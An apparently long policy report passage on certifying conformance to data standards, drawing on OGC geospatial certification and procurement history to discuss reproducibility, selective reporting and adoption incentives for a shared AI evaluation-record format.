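The GeoPackage format stores map data in a single database file. In a discussion Peter Smythe opened about GeoServer's certificates, Andrea Aime objected that the GeoPackage test suite can inspect only one file and that OGC certifies the software on a single run. GeoServer's team could have submitted a file with one table of shapes, several tables, a different coordinate system, or map images. Aime called the result a "sticker" certification and said the GeoTIFF test had the same weakness.

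The objection is sound, because passing with a table of US states wouldn't show how GeoServer writes map images. Aime thought a separate add-on could probably put several kinds of content into one file, but the project didn't officially support that add-on, so the certificate would have covered software that most users don't have.

For AI evaluation records, the certifying body should choose the inputs. It could supply recorded runs of a multiple-choice test, a conversation and an agent's work, and require the exporter to convert all of them. If a vendor supported only multiple-choice tests, the certificate would have to include that restriction.

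### Trying every product against every other

Pairwise testing tries each product against every other, which can expose faults that appear only in certain combinations.

European weather services did this at a meeting in 2014, using several client programs and map servers. In *Report of the OGC WMS Interoperability session at EGOWS 2014*, Siemen, de Vreede and colleagues found that one client, NinJo, misplaced maps from the Dutch weather service's version 1.3.0 server because the server didn't support a particular coordinate system. Another client, Metview, placed them correctly. The Dutch service's own web client had trouble with times without seconds, such as 12:30 instead of 12:30:00. NinJo's developers had already fixed several faults by the time the report was written.

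A more recent example comes from an OGC code sprint, an event where developers build and test software together. Four organisations had servers for version 2.0 of OGC API - Processes, and *Test Suite Strawman* records what happened when they tried one another's servers. The table covers seven of the tests and uses the January 2026 version of the page.

| Test | CRIM tries CubeWerx | CubeWerx tries CRIM | CRIM tries Ecere | CRIM tries GeoLabs |
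|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Conformance page | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| API definition | Not implemented | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
| Process list | Pass | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| Process description | Fail | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| Job status | Pass | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| Single job result | Pass | Fail | Not tested | Not tested |

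The Ecere and GeoLabs servers failed the conformance page check because neither listed the identifier for version 2.0 of the core class, an omission that should be easy to fix. CubeWerx found that CRIM's server gave the type of a process description in a different HTTP header from the one CubeWerx expected, and CRIM changed its server.

The results are also very incomplete. With four products there are twelve ordered pairs, because CRIM trying CubeWerx is a different test from CubeWerx trying CRIM. The teams tried only four of them, and Ecere and GeoLabs didn't test anyone. The table also marks GeoLabs' landing page as a pass, although a note further down records that a request for it returned an error. (The error concerned missing parameters, including "service".)

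For n products, the number of ordered pairs is

n × (n − 1)

Ten products make 90 pairs, twenty make 380 and fifty make 2,450. If each pair takes an hour to test, four products take a day and a half, but twenty take almost ten working weeks. Each new release affects 2 × (n − 1) pairs, where n is the number of products. If twenty products each released a new version every month, testing would take 9,120 hours a year, enough work for more than four full-time staff.

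Evaluation records are easier to test this way because a script can feed every exporter's files to every importer overnight, and people only need to investigate the failures. Evaluation interfaces are harder to test because each developer has to issue accounts and every test uses that developer's servers.

Testing each product against a shared reference takes far fewer tests than testing every pair. OGC's *Partial WMS Client Test Suite* has 29 tests that check the requests a client program sends, so the client doesn't have to be tested with every server. With twenty products and one hour per test, testing each product against a reference in both directions would take 40 hours, compared with 380 for every pair. But two products can both work with the reference and still handle a field differently if the reference never uses it. An AI programme could test every product against the reference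 and add pairwise tests for those that exchange the most records.

### Valid records that disagree

Batzner and colleagues found the Entity-Matching failure when they reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They converted the original and rerun results to the Every Eval Ever format and counted two scores for the same item as matching only if they were equal to within a billionth. Even in a shared format, the results disagreed in several ways, and each would need a different remedy.

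Batzner and colleagues ran HELM in two software environments to confirm the cause of the Entity-Matching failure. The older one, with pandas 2.0.3, reproduced the released questions, and the newer one, with pandas 2.3.3, reproduced the questions from their own run. An evaluator can prevent this problem with very little effort by storing the list of selected questions with the results, so that others don't have to draw the sample again.

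Pythia's false zeros on the reasoning benchmark were harder to explain because the shared record showed only blank answers. Batzner and colleagues had to trace the cause in HELM's lower-level files. They also found that HELM had apparently sent the original requests to Together AI, a hosting company, whereas their own run used local software. An evaluator who kept only the shared record would have lost this evidence. Also keeping the raw responses would solve the problem, but it would require more storage and add another set of files to protect.

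WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, produced a milder disagreement. About 92% of the scores matched for each model: 92.2% for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. HELM's settings for this benchmark deliberately include randomness, so two honest runs can differ. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, the probability that two independent runs agree on that item is

p² + (1 − p)²

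If a model always gets an item right, or always gets it wrong, any two runs will agree on that item. If its chance of getting the item right is one half, two runs will agree only half the time. Suppose a model's results never change on 84 of 100 items and are coin flips on the other 16. Two runs will then agree on 92 items on average, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Randomness may not explain the whole gap, because HELM's released file kept one answer for each question while the rerun kept five, so the two weren't quite comparable. An evaluator could run the same setup twice and use the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline.

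Smaller differences remained on other benchmarks, mainly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspected the serving software but couldn't rule out causes such as compression, numerical precision or a different copy of the model. An independent rerun can therefore show that a problem exists but may not identify its cause.

### Runs that nobody reports

A record can be accurate about one run and still mislead people by omitting the others. Suppose a model has an independent 83% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If an evaluator runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, the published score will average almost 89%. The record will have 100 lines, a correct total and a matching confidence interval, so it will pass every format test.

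Dropping crashed tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent completes 120 of 200 tasks and crashes on 20 others. Its score is 60%, or 67% if the evaluator drops the crashed tasks. There can be good reasons to leave tasks out, such as an outage of the evaluator's own server. The record should then give the number excluded and the reason.

Signing a log makes it difficult to delete a failure afterwards, and requires little beyond storage and looking after the keys. But an evaluator can still keep ten separate logs and show only one.

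Registering runs in advance would close most of this gap. The evaluator would give a neutral body a short plan listing the model version, the benchmark, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for calculating the final score. The body could publish only a hash of the plan at first, to keep the details private. Every registered run would eventually need a result or an explanation, and the body would publicly mark any that were overdue.

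Writing the plan might take an evaluator an hour or two. The bigger drawback is lost flexibility, because evaluators often discover halfway through that a prompt is confusing or a tool is broken. They should be free to change the plan, as long as the register keeps both versions and the report describes the change.

An evaluator could also run the test secretly before registering it. If the model is on a developer's server, the developer's access records could reveal this. A single run of 100 questions needs about 100 requests, so an evaluator that made 1,000 would need to explain why. When a developer tests its own model, no outsider can count the requests without auditing its internal systems. If two auditors each charged $1,000 a day, a five-day audit would cost $10,000, so a programme might audit a few randomly chosen developers each year rather than all of them.

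### A different model from the one released

An evaluator may test one version of a model and the developer may release another. This can happen innocently, since developers often keep improving a model until launch. The record is valid if it names the tested version, but a reader who sees only the product's name may apply the result to the wrong version.

The developer could sign a statement that links the tested version to the released one and lists any changes to the model, its system prompt or its safeguards. Signing would take little effort. It wouldn't prevent false claims, but it would make them easier to punish.

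A rerun after release gives stronger evidence. Suppose that two runs of the same model normally agree on 92% of items, while a different version agrees with the first run on only 80%. In a sample of 200 items, the evaluator would expect 184 matches if the model is the same and 160 if it is the different version. Chance would usually move the 184 by no more than about eight, so the evaluator could tell the two cases apart. The sample should include questions on the topics that matter, because two versions may agree on history and geography but respond differently to questions about weapons.

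The cost of a rerun depends mostly on the type of test. These figures come from Batzner and colleagues and exclude staff time:

| Test | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions, mid-priced model, with another model grading the answers | About $1 (estimate) |
| The same test with a more expensive model | $1.60 (estimate) |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | $87 |
| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 with Codex | $111 |
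| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 with Cocoa Agent | $342 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent | $412 |

Cost is a poor reason not to rerun a test made up of short questions. Ten repeats of the most expensive agent test in the table, however, would cost more than $4,000, a noticeable expense for a small evaluator. If the questions are secret, the second evaluator must also be trusted to see them.

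### A careful record of a poor test

None of these remedies improves a bad benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, even an honest rerun will reproduce the wrong score.

A benchmark can also become too easy to be informative. Batzner and colleagues analysed item-level results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

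1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If one model's ability equals the difficulty and another's is one point higher, they will answer 50% and 73% of such questions correctly. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, that is a gap of about 46 questions. If the two models are three and four points above the difficulty, they will score 95% and 98%, a gap of fewer than six questions. The difference in ability is the same, but the easier test can barely detect it.

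Batzner and colleagues warned that GPQA might quickly go from hard to saturated, with most models scoring near the top. Item-level data in an evaluation record let other people check whether this has happened, so the record itself doesn't need to establish it.

More complex versions of the method also estimate how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, a reviewer should check the answer key. Judging whether the benchmark measures anything useful still requires subject experts. If an expert spent half an hour on each of 198 questions at $100 an hour, the review would cost $9,900, many times as much as a rerun. But evaluators could share that cost, because one review would help everyone who used the benchmark.

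### What the certificate should say

Even careful test reports can claim more than the tests show. One report from QGIS (2023) names the exact code version tested and the optional test groups that version passed, but also states that the product "complies with the WMS 1.3.0 specification". OGC lists features that the test suite doesn't cover, such as custom dimensions, and others that it tests only if the vendor chooses them, such as maps that change over time. QGIS apparently took the broad wording from OGC's own test definition.

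A pass also applies only to the version of the standard that was tested. Vretanos (2015), in *OGC Testbed-11 WFS-T Information Exchange Architecture*, examined a Luciad server that offered three versions of the Web Feature Service, of which OGC had certified only the two older ones. When Vretanos requested version 2.0, the server returned good data in the format of version 1.1.0. Another request for features within a given area failed with an internal software error. A buyer who saw only "OGC certified" might have assumed that the certificate covered version 2.0.

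For the invented standard for evaluation records, a certificate could read:

> On 3 November 2026, Example Exporter 2.3 passed all tests for the core result and instance-level data classes of version 1.0 of the standard. The certifying body used version 1.2 of the test suite with recorded logs from Inspect and HELM. It did not test restricted disclosure or logs from other harnesses. The tests did not assess any AI model, benchmark or published score.

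The certificate's page should also give the exact harness versions, the suite's settings, the confidence interval method and a link to the full test report. The negative statements belong in the main text because many readers won't follow the link.

The programme would also have to control how companies describe the certificate in advertisements:

| Tempting claim | Claim that the evidence could support |
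|---|---|
| "Fully compliant" | "Passed the core result class of version 1.0" |
| "Interoperable with all evaluation tools" | "Exchanged the test files correctly with these four importers" |
| "Independently verified score" | "A second evaluator reran 200 of the 1,000 items on the released model" |
| "Certified safe model" | None, because the tests don't measure safety |

The third claim needs its own evidence and shouldn't appear on an exporter's certificate. If the programme later offers registration, reruns or audits, it should issue a separate statement for each, giving the date and the evaluator's name. The compliance mark could appear on the exporter's download page, but the programme shouldn't let companies put it beside a model's score.

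## Getting developers and evaluators to adopt the standard

OGC's standards spread partly because governments told their staff to buy software that followed them. An AI standard would need similar customers, because a developer whose model scores badly has little reason to make its results easier to compare.

### Buyers who name the standard

In *NSDI Standards in Software Acquisitions* (2005), the US Federal Geographic Data Committee, which sets standards for federal mapping data, told federal buyers that they must specify compliance with the standards it had adopted, including the Web Map Service, the Web Feature Service and GML, under their ISO numbers. Buyers could easily overlook this rule when choosing software that people don't think of as a mapping product. The committee gave the example of web search software, which may need to handle locations.

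The government asked less of vendors. Under Schedule 70, a set of more than 4,000 federal contracts that accounted for about $11 billion of IT sales in 2004, it only encouraged them to identify the parts of their products that supported open standards. Vendors could show this by, for example, taking part in an independent organisation's programme. OGC's programme would presumably have counted, but a certificate was optional.

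The Geospatial Data Act of 2018 bars agencies from using federal funds to collect, buy or maintain geospatial data that doesn't comply with the standards for its theme, according to the text published by Justia. The ban starts five years after those standards are established and has an exception for existing data. According to the copy on govinfo, audits for Congress must also review each agency's compliance. Agencies therefore have a good reason to want software that produces compliant data, but the limit on funds doesn't mention certified software.

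OGC would like buyers to ask for certificates. OGC's *License Agreement*, which is a white paper on procurement despite its title, offers model wording for tenders in which certified products score higher. Where OGC has no tests for a standard, the buyer can favour products in OGC's register instead, although OGC does not assert that those products are correct.

A few points in a tender can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a buyer awards 5 points out of 100 for certification and up to 40 for price, using the formula

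price points = 40 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

If two products differ only in certification and price, and the uncertified one costs $500,000, the certified one wins the contract at any price up to about $571,000. A single contract could therefore pay for even OGC's most expensive certificate. There seem to be no figures on how many tenders use OGC's wording.

### Certified products and declared ones

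In November 2025, OGC's database listed 302 certified products from 43 organisations. The number of distinct products is smaller, because OGC lists versions and components separately. Esri's ArcGIS Enterprise 10.8, for example, has twelve entries, eleven of them for database components.

Many more vendors only declare that they use a standard. An earlier OGC page reported over 300 certified products and over 750 registered ones. About 29% of the listed products were certified if the two groups don't overlap, or 40% if the larger figure includes the certified products. OGC's *Discover Self-Registered Implementations* warns that OGC has not tested the registered products and suggests that buyers ask vendors for assurances.

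So a declaration is enough for most vendors. Hexagon, which had certified more than 30 products, did tell OGC that certification is "a credential recognized when we approach new opportunities", but the quote appears on a page that promotes the programme. GeoServer kept its users through about ten years without a certificate. Public demand is well documented for the standards but not for the certificate.

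### A rule that buyers follow half the time

The Netherlands has a "comply or explain" list of open standards for government. According to NORA's *Kaders open standaarden bij inkoop*, central government IT purchases above €50,000 must follow the relevant standards on the list unless there is a weighty reason not to. Geonovum, the Dutch body for geospatial standards, confirms that the list has included Dutch versions of the Web Map Service and Web Feature Service.

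The rule is only partly effective. *Monitor Open Standaarden 2025* (de Groot, 2025) reports that experts examined 68 public tenders from 2024 and found 963 cases in which a listed standard was relevant. Buyers asked for the standard in 488 of these cases (51%), and the share has stayed around half since 2018. Only seven tenders asked for every relevant standard. The "explain" half of the rule hardly worked, since no ministry explained its omissions in its annual report.

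These figures cover every kind of IT standard, and three quarters of the relevant cases concerned internet security. Geospatial standards were relevant only 31 times in five years, so buyers of mapping software may do better or worse than average.

De Groot's explanations would apply to AI too. Many buyers don't know which standards are relevant, and in some organisations nobody is clearly responsible for them. Buyers also fear getting fewer bids, or none, if they insist on standards and dominant suppliers refuse. A ministry that wants one of the three or four strongest AI models would be in an even weaker position.

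### INSPIRE as a mandate

The EU's INSPIRE directive makes public bodies offer map services whether or not a buyer asks. It reaches OGC's standard in three steps:

- Article 11 of European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2007/2/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) requires member states to run services for finding and viewing spatial data.
- European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 976/2009* (2009) sets the rules for those services and defines a map layer by reference to EN ISO 19128, the formal version of the Web Map Service.
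- Technical guidance then explains how to meet the rules with a Web Map Service, according to GeoSolutions' *The INSPIRE GeoServer Extension*.

The extension in that last title adds INSPIRE's extra features to GeoServer, so the mandate influenced what software makers built. But INSPIRE checked services with its own validator, whose results sometimes differed from those of OGC's tests. A legal mandate for a standard can therefore create demand for conformance without creating demand for the standards body's certificate.

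The benefits for users are less clear. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) credits INSPIRE with making data easier to find and share. It also cites an evaluation that found interoperability was the most costly part and the rules were too detailed and too tied to particular technologies. The Commission puts the annual cost across the EU at between €5 million and €49 million, a range so wide that it is hard to say whether the mandate was good value. National governments bear most of this cost.

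The company wetransform, which helps public bodies comply with INSPIRE, makes a sharper criticism. Its *European Spatial Data Infrastructures* reports that following all the rules and guidance did little to reduce users' difficulties. The biggest mistake, it says, was that the EU didn't immediately base more than 90 environmental and statistical reporting duties on INSPIRE data. As a result, public bodies paid to harmonise their data and then often reported on the same subjects through a separate process. An AI mandate could avoid this by starting with a report that regulators already need and accepting it in the shared format.

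The Commission now proposes to delete INSPIRE's technical rules on interoperability and rely on general open data law. EPRS's *Omnibus VIII* (2026) reports that the Council wants to keep minimum interoperability requirements, and that the Parliament's environment committee voted 58 to 9 to keep some provisions. BILL's *Simplification of certain requirements for spatial information infrastructure in the Union* shows that negotiations were still under way on 20 November. Even so, according to wetransform, the Commission planned to switch off the central validator in March 2026, long before any change in the law could take effect.

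### Replacing a standard that the law refers to

The Dutch list shows that replacing a mandatory standard is awkward. Forum Standaardisatie's *Forumadvies Geo-standaarden generatiewissel* (2024) recommended requiring three of OGC's newer API standards and moving the two older services to a list of recommended standards. Geonovum argued that the older services were established enough not to need a mandate any more, while the newer ones could benefit from one. The main software packages already supported the new standards, so adding them cost little, but replacing map viewers on websites could be expensive.

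The city of Rotterdam sent the only response to the public consultation. It supported using the new standards but thought it was too early to demand them in tenders. It also complained that dropping the old ones departed from INSPIRE. Geonovum replied that Europe had made a mistake by naming standards in the directive itself. (The reference to the map standard is actually in the 2009 regulation, but that is also law, and the objection is the same.)

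Geonovum seems right about this, because a government can update a list of standards far more easily than a law. A transition plan also helps, and Forum Standaardisatie made one a condition. Within a year of the decision, Geonovum had to set out how long organisations could keep using only the old services.

### Two developers and one format

An example with invented figures illustrates the incentives in AI. Developer A has a slightly better model than Developer B, but buyers can't tell because each company reports its results differently. If both use a shared format, A gains $5 million a year in sales and B loses $5 million. Adoption costs each company $2 million a year if both do it, because they can share tools, and $3 million if only one does.

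| | B uses the shared format | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the shared format** | A: +3, B: −7 | A: −3, B: 0 |
| **A keeps its own** | A: 0, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

B is better off with its own format whatever A does. A would gain if both adopted the standard, but it can expect B to refuse, and it would lose 3 by going first. So neither adopts. If comparable results are worth 10 to buyers and evaluators, the total gain from adoption would be 10 + 3 − 7, or 6, but the buyers and evaluators, who would benefit most, don't decide whether A and B adopt.

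The example assumes that B knows it will do worse. If each company thought it had an even chance of having the better model, the expected change in sales would be zero, and joint adoption would cost each of them only 2. That is a reason to agree on a format for a new kind of test before anyone has published scores on it.

Now suppose that large buyers require the format, and a developer that refuses loses 8 in business.

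| | B uses the shared format | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the shared format** | A: +3, B: −7 | A: −3, B: −8 |
| **A keeps its own** | A: −8, B: −3 | A: −8, B: −8 |

Both companies now adopt, since each does better with the shared format whatever the other does. B still dislikes the result, but −7 is better than −8. A legal penalty would work the same way if refusing cost B more than 7. If the penalty were smaller, B would do better to refuse and pay it, unless B also cared about its reputation or further penalties.

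The bottom right cell assumes that buyers will buy from neither developer if neither complies. If they would buy anyway, both developers could refuse to comply and lose nothing, which is what Dutch buyers worry about. Competition between the developers can prevent this, because if A alone complied and won the 8 that B lost, A would end up with +5 instead of 0. The requirement is therefore most credible where a buyer can choose among several acceptable models.

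### A saving that might make the mandate unnecessary

The tables leave out a benefit to developers. A company that works with many evaluators may have to supply information to each in a different form, and a shared format would remove much of that work. As an evaluator, Apollo Research had the same problem when it had to port its tests into its partners' frameworks.

Suppose each separate arrangement costs a developer 0.5 a year and the shared format removes that cost. With seven evaluators, A would save 3.5, which is more than the cost of going first, so it would adopt the format without being required to. B would not adopt it until it had fifteen evaluators, when the saving of 7.5 would exceed its loss of 7. Evaluators could therefore get some developers to adopt just by agreeing to accept the same format, though the developers with the worst results would adopt last.

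Pushing adoption too hard also carries risks. One is gaming, which ISED warns about. If a tender ranks models by the score in one required field, for example, developers will train for that benchmark and give less attention to everything else. A format can also lock evaluators into existing methods. One designed a few years ago around multiple-choice tests would have had no place for an agent's scaffold or tool calls, and evaluators might have chosen simpler tests to fit the form.

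Most of this risk comes from making particular tests or scores compulsory. A rule for recording whatever test the evaluator chose is much less dangerous, especially if it allows extensions. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it wants templates to stay flexible, which is compatible with a fixed core of fields.

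### AI laws that could create demand

Several laws now require AI developers to publish information, file reports or submit to checks. None of the laws or bills below is known to specify a file format for evaluation records.

| Law or proposal | What could create demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
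| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Reports on models to the EU's AI Office, access for outside evaluators | Voluntary |
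| US federal bills | Government evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Not law in early December 2026 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. If New York later added a format to its rules, a fine of that size would not by itself change Developer B's choice in the example above.

Incident reports are an unlikely starting point for a shared evaluation record because they describe something that went wrong rather than a planned test. Illinois's frontier AI law looks more promising. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits. Records in a consistent format would help both returning auditors and new ones taking over. But if the audits mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework, the audit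 log may matter more than the evaluation scores.

The EU has the most suitable legal mechanism. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify them. Under the Act, a developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. A standards body could therefore define the record format and later revise it without a change to the law. Developers could still comply by other means, which leaves room for new methods.

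The European Commission has a quicker route when it evaluates a model itself. Its decision demanding access could set a common format for settings and logs along with the other technical terms. Each decision would bind only one developer, but the same demand to three or four developers would soon give them a reason to build an exporter.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies. A regulator testing every large developer would soon want compatible records, so any of these bills could create strong demand for the standard. None would override stronger state laws, however, so developers could face several sets of reporting rules. It would be much easier for states and the federal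 government to accept the same record than to agree on the same law.

### Contracts, purchasing and insurance

Private contracts could bring about adoption sooner than legislation. METR's agreement with OpenAI already covered what METR would receive and who would approve its report. A similar agreement could require the developer to return its model's settings in the shared format and the evaluator to publish a record in the same format. There is no public evidence that any access contract does this yet.

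No government purchasing rule is known to require it either. A buyer could adapt OGC's model wording, for instance like this:

> The bidder must supply an evaluation record for the exact model version offered, including the settings used. Records written by a certified exporter will score higher. The buyer will also accept records from an independent evaluator.

This wording is an illustration, and the second sentence makes sense only after a certification programme exists. Until then, the buyer could ask for a record that passes a public validator. The first sentence is useful even without a standard, because it lets the buyer identify which model the scores belong to.

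Governments can also pay for the work more directly. According to OGC, a contract awarded by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lets federal agencies fund OGC membership and sponsor joint projects. A similar contract for AI would help agencies that want a standard but have no easy way to pay a consortium.

A programme shouldn't count on demand from insurers. Comparable records would help them price the risk of a model's mistakes, but no insurer is known to ask for evaluation results in a shared format.

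### Who uses a shared format now

The EvalEval Coalition reports that Every Eval Ever has grown to around 229,000 results. Much of the data comes from papers and leaderboards that third parties converted to the format, so the total doesn't show how many organisations have adopted it. No leading developer is known to publish all its evaluations in this format.

Evaluators have moved further, though mostly towards a common tool. Apollo Research and Arcadia Impact both use Inspect, and the coalition's converter accepts Inspect logs, so both are close to adopting the shared record even if they never planned to.

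The most useful recent step connects the coalition's records to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. In February 2026, Hugging Face launched Community Evals, which displays scores from developers and outsiders on a model's page. Benchmark owners use Inspect's format to describe how to run their tests. The coalition's converter turns its records into the small files that Hugging Face needs, checks for conflicts with existing scores, and asks the user to confirm before submitting anything.

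Readers can follow a link from the score to the full record, but the link is optional. Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score, so a result without the link may omit the settings. A developer can also reject outsiders' submissions or hide results on its own model's page. Developer B could easily support a system like that, since it could join and still hide a bad score. A buyer should therefore get records from the evaluator or from the coalition's collection as well as from the developer's page.

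### The burden on small evaluators

An evaluator that uses Inspect, HELM or lm-eval-harness can start with an existing converter. An evaluator with its own software has to write an exporter, and the link to Hugging Face may not help it much. The converter for that link handles only four of the site's official benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), all of them sets of questions with answers, so it is currently no use to an evaluator that specialises in agents.

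Checking the records takes time too. An evaluator that publishes twenty reports a year and spends four hours checking each record would spend 80 hours, or two working weeks, on checking. If four customers each want a different format, that becomes eight weeks, a noticeable load for a team of five. A small evaluator may therefore gain more from a single format than a large developer, provided customers drop their own forms when they accept it.

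ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's impact and risk. Buyers could therefore ask for only the core fields in low-risk work and pay for the extra hours when they want more. A university group testing a translation tool shouldn't need the same paperwork as a company auditing a frontier developer in Illinois. The developer or buyer could also lend the group someone who has already used the converter for its first few records, which would probably help more than a discount on the certificate.
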